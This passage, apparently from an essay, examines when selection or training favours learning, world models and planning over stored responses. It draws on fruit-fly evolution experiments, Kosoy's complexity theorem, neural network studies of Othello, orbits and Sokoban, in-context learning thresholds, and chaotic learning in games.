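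In experiments of this type, flies encounter two egg-laying sites, one containing bitter quinine, and later choose where to lay. The experimenters decide what share of the eggs from each site will found the next generation, then observe which behaviour evolves, rather than picking out the best learners themselves.

The 2009 experiment ran for 30 generations and varied how reliably experience indicated the best action and how constant the best action was. *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009), the dissertation that describes the work, reports that the combination determined whether learning or non-learning evolved. Burnham, Dunlap and Stephens (2015) emphasise in *Experimental Evolution and Economics* that learning reduced reproductive success in some of these environments. Selection can therefore remove an ability to learn as well as improve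 it.

A second experiment ran for 40 generations and used sites that differed in both colour and smell. According to the blog post *“Prepared learning” in bats* (2016), colour predicted quinine better in some populations, and smell did in others. Flies from populations where smell was reliable became better at learning about smell than about colour, and the reverse happened where colour was reliable. Dunlap told the University of Missouri–St. Louis news site (UMSL, 2014) that the key variable was the "statistical reliability of the association between stimulus, action and consequence".

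These results are good evidence for the claim about when selection leaves a decision until run time, but much weaker evidence about what then makes the decision. The flies could already learn when the experiments began, and a fly can avoid a smell it associates with bitterness without comparing possible plans. A simple association can use local information without any search of the kind Hubinger and colleagues describe.

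### Too many situations to inherit

*Environmental complexity favors the evolution of learning* (Dridi and Lehmann, 2015) shows that learning can evolve even if the environment stays the same between generations, provided it contains too many situations for an animal to inherit a response to each. Theorists had long thought that learning could evolve only if the environment changed.

In their model, an animal has a memory with m slots, each holding a response to one stimulus, such as a predator or a type of food. Evolution can fill a slot with an inherited response, which is always correct, or leave it open for learning. The environment contains S stimuli, but the animal meets them in blocks of size B, as it might meet one set of foods and predators in a wood and another by a river. At each step, a new block replaces the current one with probability c.

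The first slot for learning spreads through a population with only inherited responses if

q × (S − m + 1) × (L − U) > C − U.

Here C is the payoff from a correct response, L the payoff from a learned one and U the payoff from a random one. The recall probability q is the chance of meeting the same stimulus twice in a row, which equals c/S + (1 − c)/B. The left-hand side is what the animal gains from being able to learn about all the stimuli it has no inherited response to, and the right-hand side is what it loses by giving up one inherited response.

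Suppose there are 20 slots, blocks of 10 stimuli and a 10% chance of a new block, with payoffs of 10 for a correct response, 5.5 for a learned one and 1 for a random one. The right-hand side is then 9. With 40 stimuli in the environment, the left-hand side is about 8.7, so learning just fails to spread. With 400 stimuli it is about 155, and learning spreads easily. But if the animal faces all 400 at once instead of in blocks of 10, it rarely meets the same one twice in a row, so the left-hand side drops to about 4.3 and learning fails again. Whether learning spreads therefore depends on both the number of situations and whether the animal meets them in an order that lets it use what it has learned.

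Dridi and Lehmann relate their measure of complexity to the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's environmental complexity thesis, which holds that the function of cognition is to enable an agent to deal with environmental complexity. Godfrey-Smith uses "complexity" to mean the variety of conditions that the environment can present. The thesis is about what cognition is for, and it doesn't imply that every complex environment will produce cognition. The environment with 400 stimuli at once, for example, is complex but selects for inherited responses.

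### A policy shorter than its environment

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has sketched a theorem about the extreme case of this mismatch, in which a policy with a finite description acts in an environment whose description is infinite.

The Kolmogorov complexity of something is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. For a typical record of a million coin tosses, no program much shorter than the record can produce it. Kosoy considers an environment μ with infinite complexity, so no finite program can reproduce it. The policy π and the rule that assigns rewards are both computable, so each has a finite program.

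The theorem assumes that π is optimal for μ in the limit of slow discounting. With a discount factor γ, a reward that arrives n steps from now counts for γⁿ of its value. If V is the total discounted reward that π can expect and V* the highest total that any policy can expect, the condition is that

(1 − γ)(V* − V) → 0 as γ → 1.

In other words, the average shortfall per step disappears as the distant future comes to count almost as much as the present.

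If μ were the only environment for which π is optimal in this sense, then "the environment for which π is optimal" would completely describe μ. This description is finite, because π and the reward rule have finite descriptions, but we assumed μ has none. So π must be optimal for other environments too, and Kosoy concludes that there must be infinitely many. A policy that does as well as possible in each of infinitely many environments, without being told which one it is in, behaves like a learning algorithm for that whole family.

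A finite example shows how large the family is. Suppose the shortest description of an environment takes a million bits, while the policy and the reward rule together take 10,000. One could describe the environment by giving the policy, the rule and the environment's position in a list of all those for which the policy is optimal. The whole description needs a million bits, so the position must take up about 990,000 of them. The list must therefore contain something like 2^990,000 environments.

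Two assumptions make learning viable. The agent must discount future rewards slowly, so that mistakes made while learning barely reduce its long-run performance. The environment must also have no traps, which are mistakes that permanently reduce what the agent can achieve, or a finite description must cover them all so that the policy can avoid them from the start. Animals rarely have either advantage. A poisonous berry, for example, can kill an animal before it can use what it learned.

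The argument is still a sketch. A rigorous version has to specify what counts as a description, because some mathematical objects have finite definitions but no program can compute them. Kosoy also leaves open whether the theorem can include limits on computing time and memory.

A more basic problem is that the complexity may be irrelevant to the task. Suppose a room's wallpaper follows an endless random pattern, but the only useful action is always to press the left button. The environment is infinitely complex, yet the policy "press left" is optimal in it and in infinitely many rooms with other wallpaper. The theorem applies even though this policy learns nothing. Kosoy does describe cases where learning is needed, in which an infinite series of arbitrary choices specifies the environment in more and more detail. But to conclude that selection favours real learning, we must also assume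 that the environments in the family call for different actions.

### What thinking costs

Reasoning also takes time and energy, which neither Kosoy's sketch nor the table of stored routes includes. Suppose the guard in the building with 20 doors has regular habits, so eight lists account for 95% of mornings. A table of eight routes takes 160 bits and gets the robot there on time at least 95% of the time. If the general procedure always finds a route but takes so long that the robot is late on 6% of mornings, it succeeds only 94% of the time. Selection for punctuality will keep the small table, even though the building has more than a million possible states. Selection depends on how often situations occur and how much they affect the score, so counting possible situations can greatly exaggerate the advantage of reasoning.

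Hubinger and colleagues accept that simple rules are sometimes enough. For example, a short list of rules can play noughts and crosses perfectly. They expect that penalising the length of a system's description would favour learned optimisers, while penalising running time would work against them by shifting effort back to the selection process. They also conjecture that neither the smallest logic circuit that solves a problem nor the one with the fewest layers is ever a learned optimiser. A circuit has no loops, so each step of a search would need its own gates.

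Researchers have measured some of the costs of learning in fruit flies. According to *Learning ability and longevity* (2008), flies from populations selected for better learning had shorter lives. Flies from other populations, selected for long life, were almost 40% worse at learning when young, although the difference disappeared with age. Burnham and colleagues cite another experiment in which flies that had evolved to learn better competed less successfully with other flies for survival. *Evolutionary ecology of learning*, a review of such experiments, suggests that these trade-offs may be one reason fruit flies have not evolved to learn as well as they could. In *Reliability, uncertainty, and costs in the evolution of animal learning*, Dunlap and Stephens (2016) argue that predictions should also include opportunity costs, or what an animal gives up by spending time learning.

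Reasoning does not help with some kinds of variety. If the guard kept the list secret and changed the locks at random every minute, no calculation before setting off would help the robot. Selection may then favour something other than better decisions. *Environmental predictability drives different routes to adaptation* reports on fruit flies that evolved under different patterns of temperature. Predictable changes favoured flies that survived better in the heat, while unpredictable changes favoured flies with altered reproduction. Neither adaptation required reasoning, so even predictable variety may select for physical toughness rather than better reasoning.

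Search may also be hard to reach in small steps. Hubinger and colleagues warn that much of the algorithm may have to be in place before it improves performance. Simple learning seems easier to reach. In Dridi and Lehmann's model, a single slot for learning can spread even if learned responses are only slightly better than random ones, as long as the environment has enough stimuli and the animal meets them in a predictable enough order. No comparable result shows a gradual route from learned associations to general reasoning.

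None of these conditions requires rivals. A guard, a changing food supply or an experimenter with quinine can provide the variety, and in the fly experiments an egg from the favoured site was more likely to survive whatever other flies did. Rivals could add variety, but the same argument implies that they favour reasoning only if an agent's observations help to predict their behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that other agents might also matter for another reason. People search for good actions, so a system that learns to predict people may need machinery for reasoning about search, which it could then use to choose its own actions.

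## What does training a network without rivals produce?

Harris set neural networks aside because ordinary training involves no competition, but that makes them a useful comparison. If training against a fixed score produces systems that model their surroundings and plan, then neither ability requires rivals. Experiments on trained networks also show whether selection can produce the capable agents that the world-model theorems assume.

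### One network, adjusted a little at a time

Evolution works on a population. Its members vary, some leave more offspring than others, and the offspring inherit much of what made their parents successful. Gradient descent has no population and no reproduction. Only one network exists at any moment, and the procedure changes it directly. For each parameter *w*, it calculates how fast the error L rises as *w* increases, then takes a small step the other way:

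w_new = w_old − η · ∂L/∂w.

η sets the size of the step. If the error rises by 2 for each unit increase in *w*, and η is 0.01, then *w* falls by 0.02. In the usual version, stochastic gradient descent, each step uses a small random batch of examples. The rejected candidates in this selection are nearby parameter settings, which never exist as separate networks.

Evolution can maintain several designs in different individuals, and mutations can add new parts. Gradient descent normally starts from an architecture that an engineer has fixed, and apart from some random variation, it can only follow paths along which the error keeps falling. But it computes a direction of improvement for millions of parameters at once, whereas mutations arise regardless of whether they help.

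Gradient descent can also favour one solution over others that score equally well. *Learning the identity* (2026) analyses a two-layer network that learns to return its input from examples containing random errors. If the input is a single number *x*, the network calculates (1 + w₂)(1 + w₁)*x*, so any pair of parameters that makes (1 + w₂)(1 + w₁) equal 1 is perfect. For example, both parameters can be 0, which leaves *x* unchanged, or w₁ can be 1 and w₂ can be −0.5, which doubles *x* and then halves it. Training still repeatedly ends up near particular solutions, because its steps have a finite size and its batches are noisy. A theorem about the best designs couldn't predict this, since all these designs are equally good.

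### A board reconstructed from a list of moves

In the board game Othello, players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any opposing discs they trap, so the legal moves depend on the whole position. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a network that received only lists of moves and learned to continue them legally. The researchers trained a probe, a small separate classifier, to read the contents of each square from the network's internal activity. The probe recovered the board, which the network had never seen. In some situations, altering this internal board also changed the network's moves to match.

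Linear probes, the simplest kind, did poorly in that experiment. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the network codes each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the viewpoint of the player about to move, instead of as black, white or empty. Linear probes work well with this coding. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them had learned the board layout and represented it in similar ways.

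In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) predicted what a network's internal model should look like before they looked for it. They generated training data with small machines that move between hidden states and emit a symbol at each move. One machine repeats a cycle of 0, then 1, then a random choice of 0 or 1. An observer who knows this rule still has to work out where the machine is in the cycle.

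Suppose the observer starts by assigning each of the three positions a probability of 1/3, and then sees a 1. The fixed 1 always produces this symbol, and the random digit does so half the time. The odds are therefore two to one that the observer has just seen the fixed 1 and that a random digit comes next. If the next symbol is also a 1, the observer can be certain that the second 1 was the random digit and that a 0 will follow.

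Such beliefs can differ even when they give the same prediction for the next symbol. For example, 0 and 1 are equally likely both at the start and after the observer has seen 1 and then 0, but the next two symbols could both be 0 only at the start. An observer who remembered only the odds for the next symbol would lose this distinction and make worse predictions later.

Shai and colleagues plotted each possible belief as a point and tested whether the same arrangement of points appeared inside transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. For a machine with three hidden states, the beliefs form a fractal, and the researchers found a close copy of it when they projected the network's 64-dimensional activity onto a suitably chosen plane. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the pattern collapsed to a point, so the fractal wasn't an artefact of the fitting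 method.

A second machine has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the network's internal states matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, but matched distances between next-symbol predictions with an R² of only 0.31. Training the network to predict only the next symbol had therefore produced a model of the more distant future. But these machines have few hidden states and fixed rules, so the experiment doesn't show how far the result extends to richer environments.

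### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested a harder case. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. If the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should have needed only a few examples to do this.

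The predicted forces were poor. Vafa and colleagues used a formula-searching program to find the law that best fit these predictions. The true force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², for masses m₁ and m₂ a distance r apart. For one sample of solar systems, the program found a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and it found a different nonsensical law for each of the other four samples. It found the correct law every time when it used predictions from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

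The force test is somewhat unfair. The simulated planets didn't pull on one another, and a planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same path whatever its mass. The orbits therefore contained very little information about the planets' masses, which Newton's formula includes. But when Vafa and colleagues trained the network on simple functions of the planets' masses, positions and velocities, it often gave different answers for solar systems in nearly identical states, which the lack of information about mass can't explain.

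The researchers also returned to Othello, where trained networks did no better than untrained ones at some new tasks of this kind. One measure, for example, is whether a network, after further training on a few examples, gives the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same board. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70, and an untrained one scored 0.71. When the researchers trained networks to draw the board, the drawings were often wrong but still allowed the same legal moves as the true board.

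This is consistent with the earlier Othello results. A probe can show that information about the board is present somewhere in a network, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network relies on that information when learning something new. Training rewarded only legal moves, so two boards with the same legal moves could share one internal description without hurting performance in training. Like the closed shutter in the cellar, the network contained as much of a model as its task required, and a wider range of tasks might have required more.

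### Planning without an opponent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. Nothing in the puzzle adapts to the player. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that learned Sokoban by trial and error. The network was model-free, meaning it had no built-in component for prediction.

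The researchers first looked in the network for the direction from which the player would next step onto each square and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Linear probes recovered both much better from the network's internal activity than from the board alone. When the researchers drew the results as arrows, they usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network extended several routes at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes replaced a blocked route.

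To test whether the routes guided the network's moves, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short path and a long one. They then edited the network's activity to erase the short path and mark the start of the long one. The network took the long path in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which of its three layers they edited, compared with about 30% after random edits of similar size. Redirecting a box worked less often, in 56% to 81% of cases.

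The network also improved when the researchers gave it extra time by making it stand still for five steps before its first move. Its internal routes became more accurate and it solved more levels. This benefit appeared at about the same point in training as the routes. The network thus comes close to a learned optimiser in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues, although the evidence that it compares plans by their consequences comes mostly from individual examples.

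In this case at least, a fixed score was enough to produce planning, but the design of the network made planning easier. Its memory has one location for each square of the board, and it runs three rounds of calculation before every move. Sokoban also meets the conditions under which search should help: the levels vary, the player sees the whole board, and mistakes are permanent. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a more ordinary network and in a small version of *Pac-Man*, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

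### How much variety produces a general solution?

The example of the robot and the building full of doors suggested that a general procedure should replace stored answers once there are enough situations. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, measured how many situations this takes in a transformer. Their task is like working out prices in many shops that sell the same eight goods, where each shop has its own secret prices. The network is given a series of baskets from one shop, with slightly inaccurate totals, and has to predict the total for the next basket.

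One solution is to memorise the price list of every shop in the training data, then use the baskets to identify the shop. Another is to estimate the prices from the baskets alone, using ridge regression, a standard statistical method. Memorising gives the best possible score on the training shops but fails in a new one, whereas estimation works in any shop.

Raventós and colleagues varied the number of shops. With up to about 64, the network behaved like the memoriser, and as the number rose it became more like the estimator. The effect of further training reversed at a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ shops (16,384 and 32,768). Below this threshold, more examples from the same shops made the network more like the memoriser. Above it, they made the network more like the estimator, so selection favoured the general solution even though memorising would still have scored better on the training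 shops.

The threshold depended on the network as well as the data. A smaller network switched between 2¹¹ and 2¹² shops, and penalising large parameters also lowered the threshold. With 16 or 32 goods instead of eight, the threshold only doubled or quadrupled, although the number of shops needed to cover the possible price lists grows exponentially with the number of goods.

Later experiments used sequences from Markov chains, in which each state depends, with fixed probabilities, on the one before. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) found a similar threshold at about 64 chains. A network they trained on 128 chains first learned to handle new chains, then got worse at them with more training as it came to rely on memorised ones.

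*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) explains this with two thresholds in the number of chains. The first depends on whether the network memorises the chains before it forms the circuit for the general solution. That circuit takes the same time to form however many chains there are, while memorising takes longer with more chains, so with few chains memorising happens first. The second threshold depends on the network's capacity. Above it, the network can't reliably store the chains, and the general solution seems to last indefinitely. Between the two thresholds, the general solution appears first and later gives way to memorising. The time before this switch grows roughly as the inverse square of the distance to the second threshold, so halving that distance makes the general solution last about four times as long.

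Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, describe the same pattern as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. As a simplified example, suppose the memorised solution takes 100,000 more bits to describe than the general one but reduces error by 0.1 bits on each training example. After a million examples, the total reduction in error equals the extra description length. With twice as many tasks, the memorised solution might take 200,000 extra bits to describe. It would also reduce error by less, because a larger sample of tasks is more like the full range. If the reduction fell to 0.05 bits per example, it would take four million examples to equal the extra description length. In their experiments, too, the time before memorising took over rose faster than the number of tasks. Their model has only three adjustable parameters and predicts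 the networks' outputs almost perfectly without using information about their internal workings.

These results support the argument that variety favours procedures over stored answers, even without rivals. But the procedures are general only within one family of problems. A network that can infer the prices in any shop has learned a single statistical method and is still far from being able to reason about unfamiliar situations.

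### The same skull from two processes

Networks that behave identically can differ internally. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares small networks that each draw one picture by turning the coordinates of a point into a colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from 15 at a time. The site's evolutionary program then altered the networks behind the chosen pictures, sometimes adding neurons. Over many generations this produced a skull, a butterfly and thousands of other recognisable images. The researchers used gradient descent to train another network, with random starting parameters, to draw the same skull.

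The two skulls looked the same. In the evolved network, symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing a single parameter might open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the two halves of the skull came from a patchwork of unrelated patterns that became symmetrical only in the last layer, and changing a parameter distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure "fractured" because it represents one regularity several times, and "entangled" because it mixes unrelated features. They suspect that similar disorder in large models limits how well those models generalise and learn.

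The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show that evolution alone produced the better design. Picbreeder's visitors had no fixed target and could follow whatever looked interesting, while gradient descent trained networks to match a finished picture. The evolved networks also started small and grew. Kumar and colleagues expect evolution toward a single fixed objective to produce the same disorder. Rivalry doesn't explain the difference either, because no Picbreeder network observed or responded to another.

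Gradient descent can also produce tidier networks, though a good score doesn't guarantee them. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress the internal activity of the first, and rewarded the first for being easy to compress. This made the networks that draw Picbreeder images visibly more regular. They also tried the method on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. In a typical run without it, a transformer fitted its training examples in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to solve problems it hadn't seen. With the method, the median network reached that point about 12 times faster.

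### Competition between circuits

Harris's exemption for neural networks needs qualifying, because the parts of a network can compete even when the network has no rivals. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to label handwritten characters. Each example showed two labelled characters, followed by a third of the same type as one of them. The labels never changed during training, so a network could copy the label of the matching character or remember each character's label.

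The researchers swapped the two labels to find out which strategy a network was using. Early in training, the network followed the swapped labels, so it was copying. Later, despite the swap, it gave the label it had learned for that character, as long as that label appeared somewhere in the example. The two strategies coexisted between roughly 3 million and 20 million training examples, after which the second dominated.

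The two strategies also helped each other. Both used the same circuit in the network's second layer, which hardly changed when the first layer switched from one strategy to the other. Copying could not emerge quickly by itself and depended on the slow development of the strategy that later replaced it. Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition", a term from game theory.

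Such circuits resemble rivals in that each one's success depends on what the others do. Once one circuit gets the answers right, little error remains, so gradient descent strengthens the others less. But the circuits all share one score, so none gains by making another fail, and none has to predict another's next move to defeat it. The characters to label also don't get harder as the circuits improve. This kind of competition can determine whether a network memorises or generalises without creating the growing complexity that Harris had in mind.

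### Learning from people who compete

Language models are a more complicated case because people wrote the text they learn from. In the first stage of training, a fixed rule scores the model on how well it predicts the next word, and the writers don't react to its predictions. But the writers were bargaining, arguing, deceiving, teaching and helping one another. Andreas argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that predicting such text involves inferring the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced it.

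Suppose a seller writes that £900 is the lowest possible price for a car, and the buyer has just learned that the seller must leave the country tomorrow. A language model can better predict the buyer's reply, and so improve its score, if it represents what the buyer wants, what the buyer knows and what the seller doesn't know the buyer knows, even though it never bargains with either of them. Andreas attributes many of the errors made by 2022 language models to failures to model people in this way. Their text was often grammatical but not something a person with consistent beliefs and goals would write.

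A model can learn about actions from text in a similar way. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that predicting what comes next can train several abilities, depending on the text. The words that follow "she dropped the glass" describe a consequence, while those that follow "to get into the locked house, she" describe a choice of action. A predictor can therefore learn both a model of the world and a policy from the same score.

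Language models are thus trained on a fixed score but learn from the products of interactive competition. If one of them is good at modelling rivals, this doesn't show that a fixed score would produce that ability from data without people in it.

Researchers call this ability theory of mind, which means predicting others by attributing beliefs, preferences or reasoning to them. The usual test is the Sally-Anne story. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Someone who tracks Sally's beliefs will predict that she looks in the basket when she returns. A language model might give the same answer because the story is famous. If Sally watched Anne through a window, she would look in the box, and a model that had only learned the usual ending would get this wrong. Success on one version is therefore weak evidence of theory of mind, much weaker than success across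 many unfamiliar versions.

Recent discussion has focused on this weakness in the tests. *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), the proceedings of a workshop held that January, reports that scientists and engineers still disagree about what theory of mind in an AI system would be. One speaker, the psychologist Geoff Bird, called on researchers to abandon inadequate tests and argued that the core of theory of mind is consistency across contexts. The workshop also ran a contest to devise problems that go beyond the Sally-Anne story.

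Failures in ordinary use are another kind of evidence. In the same volume, Kim, Islam and Goel describe an assistant that has introduced more than 11,000 online students to classmates with shared interests. It uses a language model to interpret what students write about themselves, and students often asked for corrections, partly because the model had misread them. For example, it might conclude that someone who was born in Seoul and works in Atlanta lives in Seoul. This is a fairly basic mistake, but the example doesn't show how often current models make it or whether they would fail to track a false belief.

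Language models train on text full of people predicting one another, so even a conclusive test of how well they understand other minds could not establish where that ability came from. Isolating the effect of rivalry requires comparing systems that learn without human text, some with opponents that adapt to them and some without.

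## How complicated does the world become when it is full of rivals?

Harris's conjecture begins with the claim that competitors soon make even a simple environment complex, whereas a Sokoban level doesn't become harder because a network has learned to solve it. Game theory supports the narrower claim that rivals can make a very simple environment almost impossible to predict, but that an agent can't always do better by reasoning about it.

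### Why a goalkeeper is harder to predict than the weather

Unlike the weather, a rival can change its behaviour in response to being predicted. If a footballer notices that a goalkeeper usually dives left and starts shooting to the right, the goalkeeper has a reason to start diving right. The footballer's knowledge goes out of date because the footballer used it. The goalkeeper also benefits from being hard to predict, and may be studying the footballer with an equally complex brain.

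*Unlearnable Games and "Satisficing" Decisions* (2023) points out that each agent's surroundings can keep changing just because the other agents are learning. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, note that an agent's expected reward can therefore change even if its own policy doesn't. Its past experience then comes from opponents who no longer play the same way.

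This undermines the usual way of training agents by trial and error, which strengthens whatever worked before. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agent among learners should instead act on a prediction of what the others will do next. But the others may be predicting the agent too, so a full prediction would have to include their predictions of its predictions, and so on.

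### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

Rivals don't have to be clever to be hard to predict. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, simulated two players who learn rock-paper-scissors by a very simple rule. Each player makes each move with a certain frequency *x*, which changes at the rate

dx/dt = x × (average payoff of the move − average payoff of the player).

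Suppose the opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, paper earns an average of 1/4 per round, rock earns 0 and scissors loses 1/4. A player who started by playing each move equally often will therefore shift from scissors towards paper. The opponent then has a reason to play more scissors, even though neither player plans or has a model of the other.

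The same equation describes evolution in two interacting populations if *x* is the share of individuals of each type, so the results also apply to selection among individuals that never learn.

When ties were worth nothing, the frequencies followed regular paths around the equilibrium, where both players choose each move a third of the time and neither can gain by changing strategy alone. The researchers then made ties worth ε to one player and −ε to the other, which keeps the game zero-sum. Of the five starting points they tested, three led to chaos when ε was 0.25, and four did when it was 0.5. Chaos here means that tiny differences between two starting positions grew exponentially.

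In the most chaotic case, differences grew at a rate of about 0.06 per unit of time, or tenfold about every 37 units. Measuring the players' frequencies a thousand times more precisely would extend a forecast by only about 112 units. Regular and chaotic paths also lie so close together that an approximate measurement can't show which kind the players are on.

A few lines of code can still describe the game and both players, so this environment has low Kolmogorov complexity. Rivals can therefore make prediction much harder than you would expect from the length of their description.

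Under chaos, each player's average payoff over time equalled the payoff at equilibrium. Regular behaviour is riskier, because an opponent that can extrapolate even crudely could exploit it. Sato and colleagues conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will end up either at equilibrium or in chaos, since neither leaves a pattern that an opponent can use. Their simulations didn't test this conjecture, because they included only simple learners.

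### Games with fifty moves

Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, investigated how common such behaviour is. They generated two-player games at random, with 50 possible moves for each player. Each player keeps a score Q for every move and updates it after each round:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + the move's latest average payoff.

The player then chooses each move with a probability proportional to e^(βQ). The parameter α controls forgetting, from α = 0, where all past rounds count equally, to α = 1, where only the latest round counts. With α at 0.01, a result loses half its influence after about 69 rounds. β controls how strongly a player favours moves with higher scores. A third parameter, Γ, describes how the players' payoffs are related. It is −1 in a zero-sum game and 0 if the payoffs are uncorrelated.

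Learning usually settled down when the game was close to zero-sum and the players forgot quickly. With long memories and unrelated payoffs, the players usually cycled or became chaotic. The most complicated behaviour appeared when memories were long and Γ was about −0.6, so that the players' interests conflicted but not completely. The researchers couldn't explain why. In one such run, a move could be almost impossible for long periods, with a probability as low as 10⁻⁷², and then suddenly become highly likely.

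This matters for Harris's claim because the purest form of rivalry, a zero-sum game, was often the easiest to learn. The number of players also matters. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) found that the range of parameters for which learning settles down shrinks to zero as the number of players grows.

An observer could predict a simple cycle by looking for similar moments in the past. In chaos with many dimensions, similar moments almost never recur, so the observer would need an impossible amount of data. Galla and Farmer conjecture that some games are unlearnable because any learning method would lead to this kind of chaos. Their evidence is limited because they tested only one family of learning rules. Their payoff tables were also random, with much less structure to learn than chess or football, so a player who had learned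 about one move knew nothing about similar ones.

People who do think about their opponents can behave in regular patterns. *Cyclic Game Dynamics Driven by Iterated Reasoning* reports that groups of people playing a many-player version of rock-paper-scissors clustered together and, as they reasoned about one another, moved through the choices in stable cycles rather than reaching an equilibrium or becoming chaotic.

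### Memory that grows through competition

Chaos makes rivals harder to predict without making them any more sophisticated. In Kristian Lindgren's 1991 paper *Evolutionary Phenomena in Simple Dynamics*, the rivals themselves became more complex. Lindgren simulated a population of strategies for the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The strategies played long series of rounds, sometimes made the wrong move, and reproduced according to their scores.

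Each strategy was a table of responses. The simplest tables used only the opponent's last move. Those with a memory of two also used the player's own last move, and each further move doubled the size of the table. A mutation could duplicate a table, which lengthened the memory by one move without changing the strategy's behaviour. Later mutations could then make the two copies differ, so selection could produce longer memories in small steps.

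A longer memory can improve a strategy's payoff. Tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, needs a memory of one. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, they take turns defecting until another mistake interrupts the pattern. A strategy with a memory of two can avoid this by cooperating whenever both players made the same move in the last round. After a mistake, both defect once and then cooperate again. But a player who always defects against this strategy alternates between payoffs of 5 and 1, for an average of 3, the same as for mutual cooperation. A strategy that punishes for two rounds before cooperating again lowers this average to (5 + 1 + 1)/3, or about 2.3, but it needs a longer memory.

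Lindgren's populations were stable for long periods between rapid takeovers, and the strategies' memory tended to grow. Some runs reached strategies with a memory of four that newcomers couldn't displace. This supports Harris, because the game's rules never changed and each successful strategy made it possible for a more complex one to do better. But a memory of four requires a table of only 16 responses. Competition had made the tables larger, but the strategies still only looked up their responses.

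### A rival as complex as the agent

An agent could learn to predict Lindgren's strategies by listing the possible tables and ruling them out one by one. Prediction becomes much harder when the rival is doing the same.

In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) studied players who start with beliefs about each other's strategies, update them by the rules of probability, and always choose the best response to their current beliefs. They proved that these players eventually predict each other accurately and play approximately an equilibrium of the repeated game. The main condition is that each player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning they give positive probability to the opponent's actual strategy.

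A player can learn to predict an opponent even if the player initially gives the opponent's true strategy a probability of only 1/1,024. The player then assigns every sequence of moves at least 1/1,024 of the probability it has under the true strategy. Halving a probability adds one bit of surprise, so over the entire game the player can be at most ten bits more surprised than someone who knew the strategy from the start. Because this total is limited, serious prediction errors must eventually become rare.

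It is hard to find beliefs that meet the condition for both players. Suppose Alice assumes that Bob remembers at most three rounds. To find out which three-round strategy Bob is using, she keeps count of his moves over the whole game, so her strategy needs more than three rounds of memory. If Bob reasons the same way about Alice, each is using a strategy that the other considered impossible. Raising the limit to ten rounds doesn't help, because the best response then needs more than ten.

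*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small set of strategies that avoids this regress. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each strategy in the set cooperates until some fixed round or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. The best response to any mixture of these strategies is also in the set. This is no longer true if tit-for-tat is added.

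*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) showed that this problem arises in many repeated games. If the players in these games hold sufficiently diverse beliefs and respond to them optimally, each will choose a strategy that the other had ruled out.

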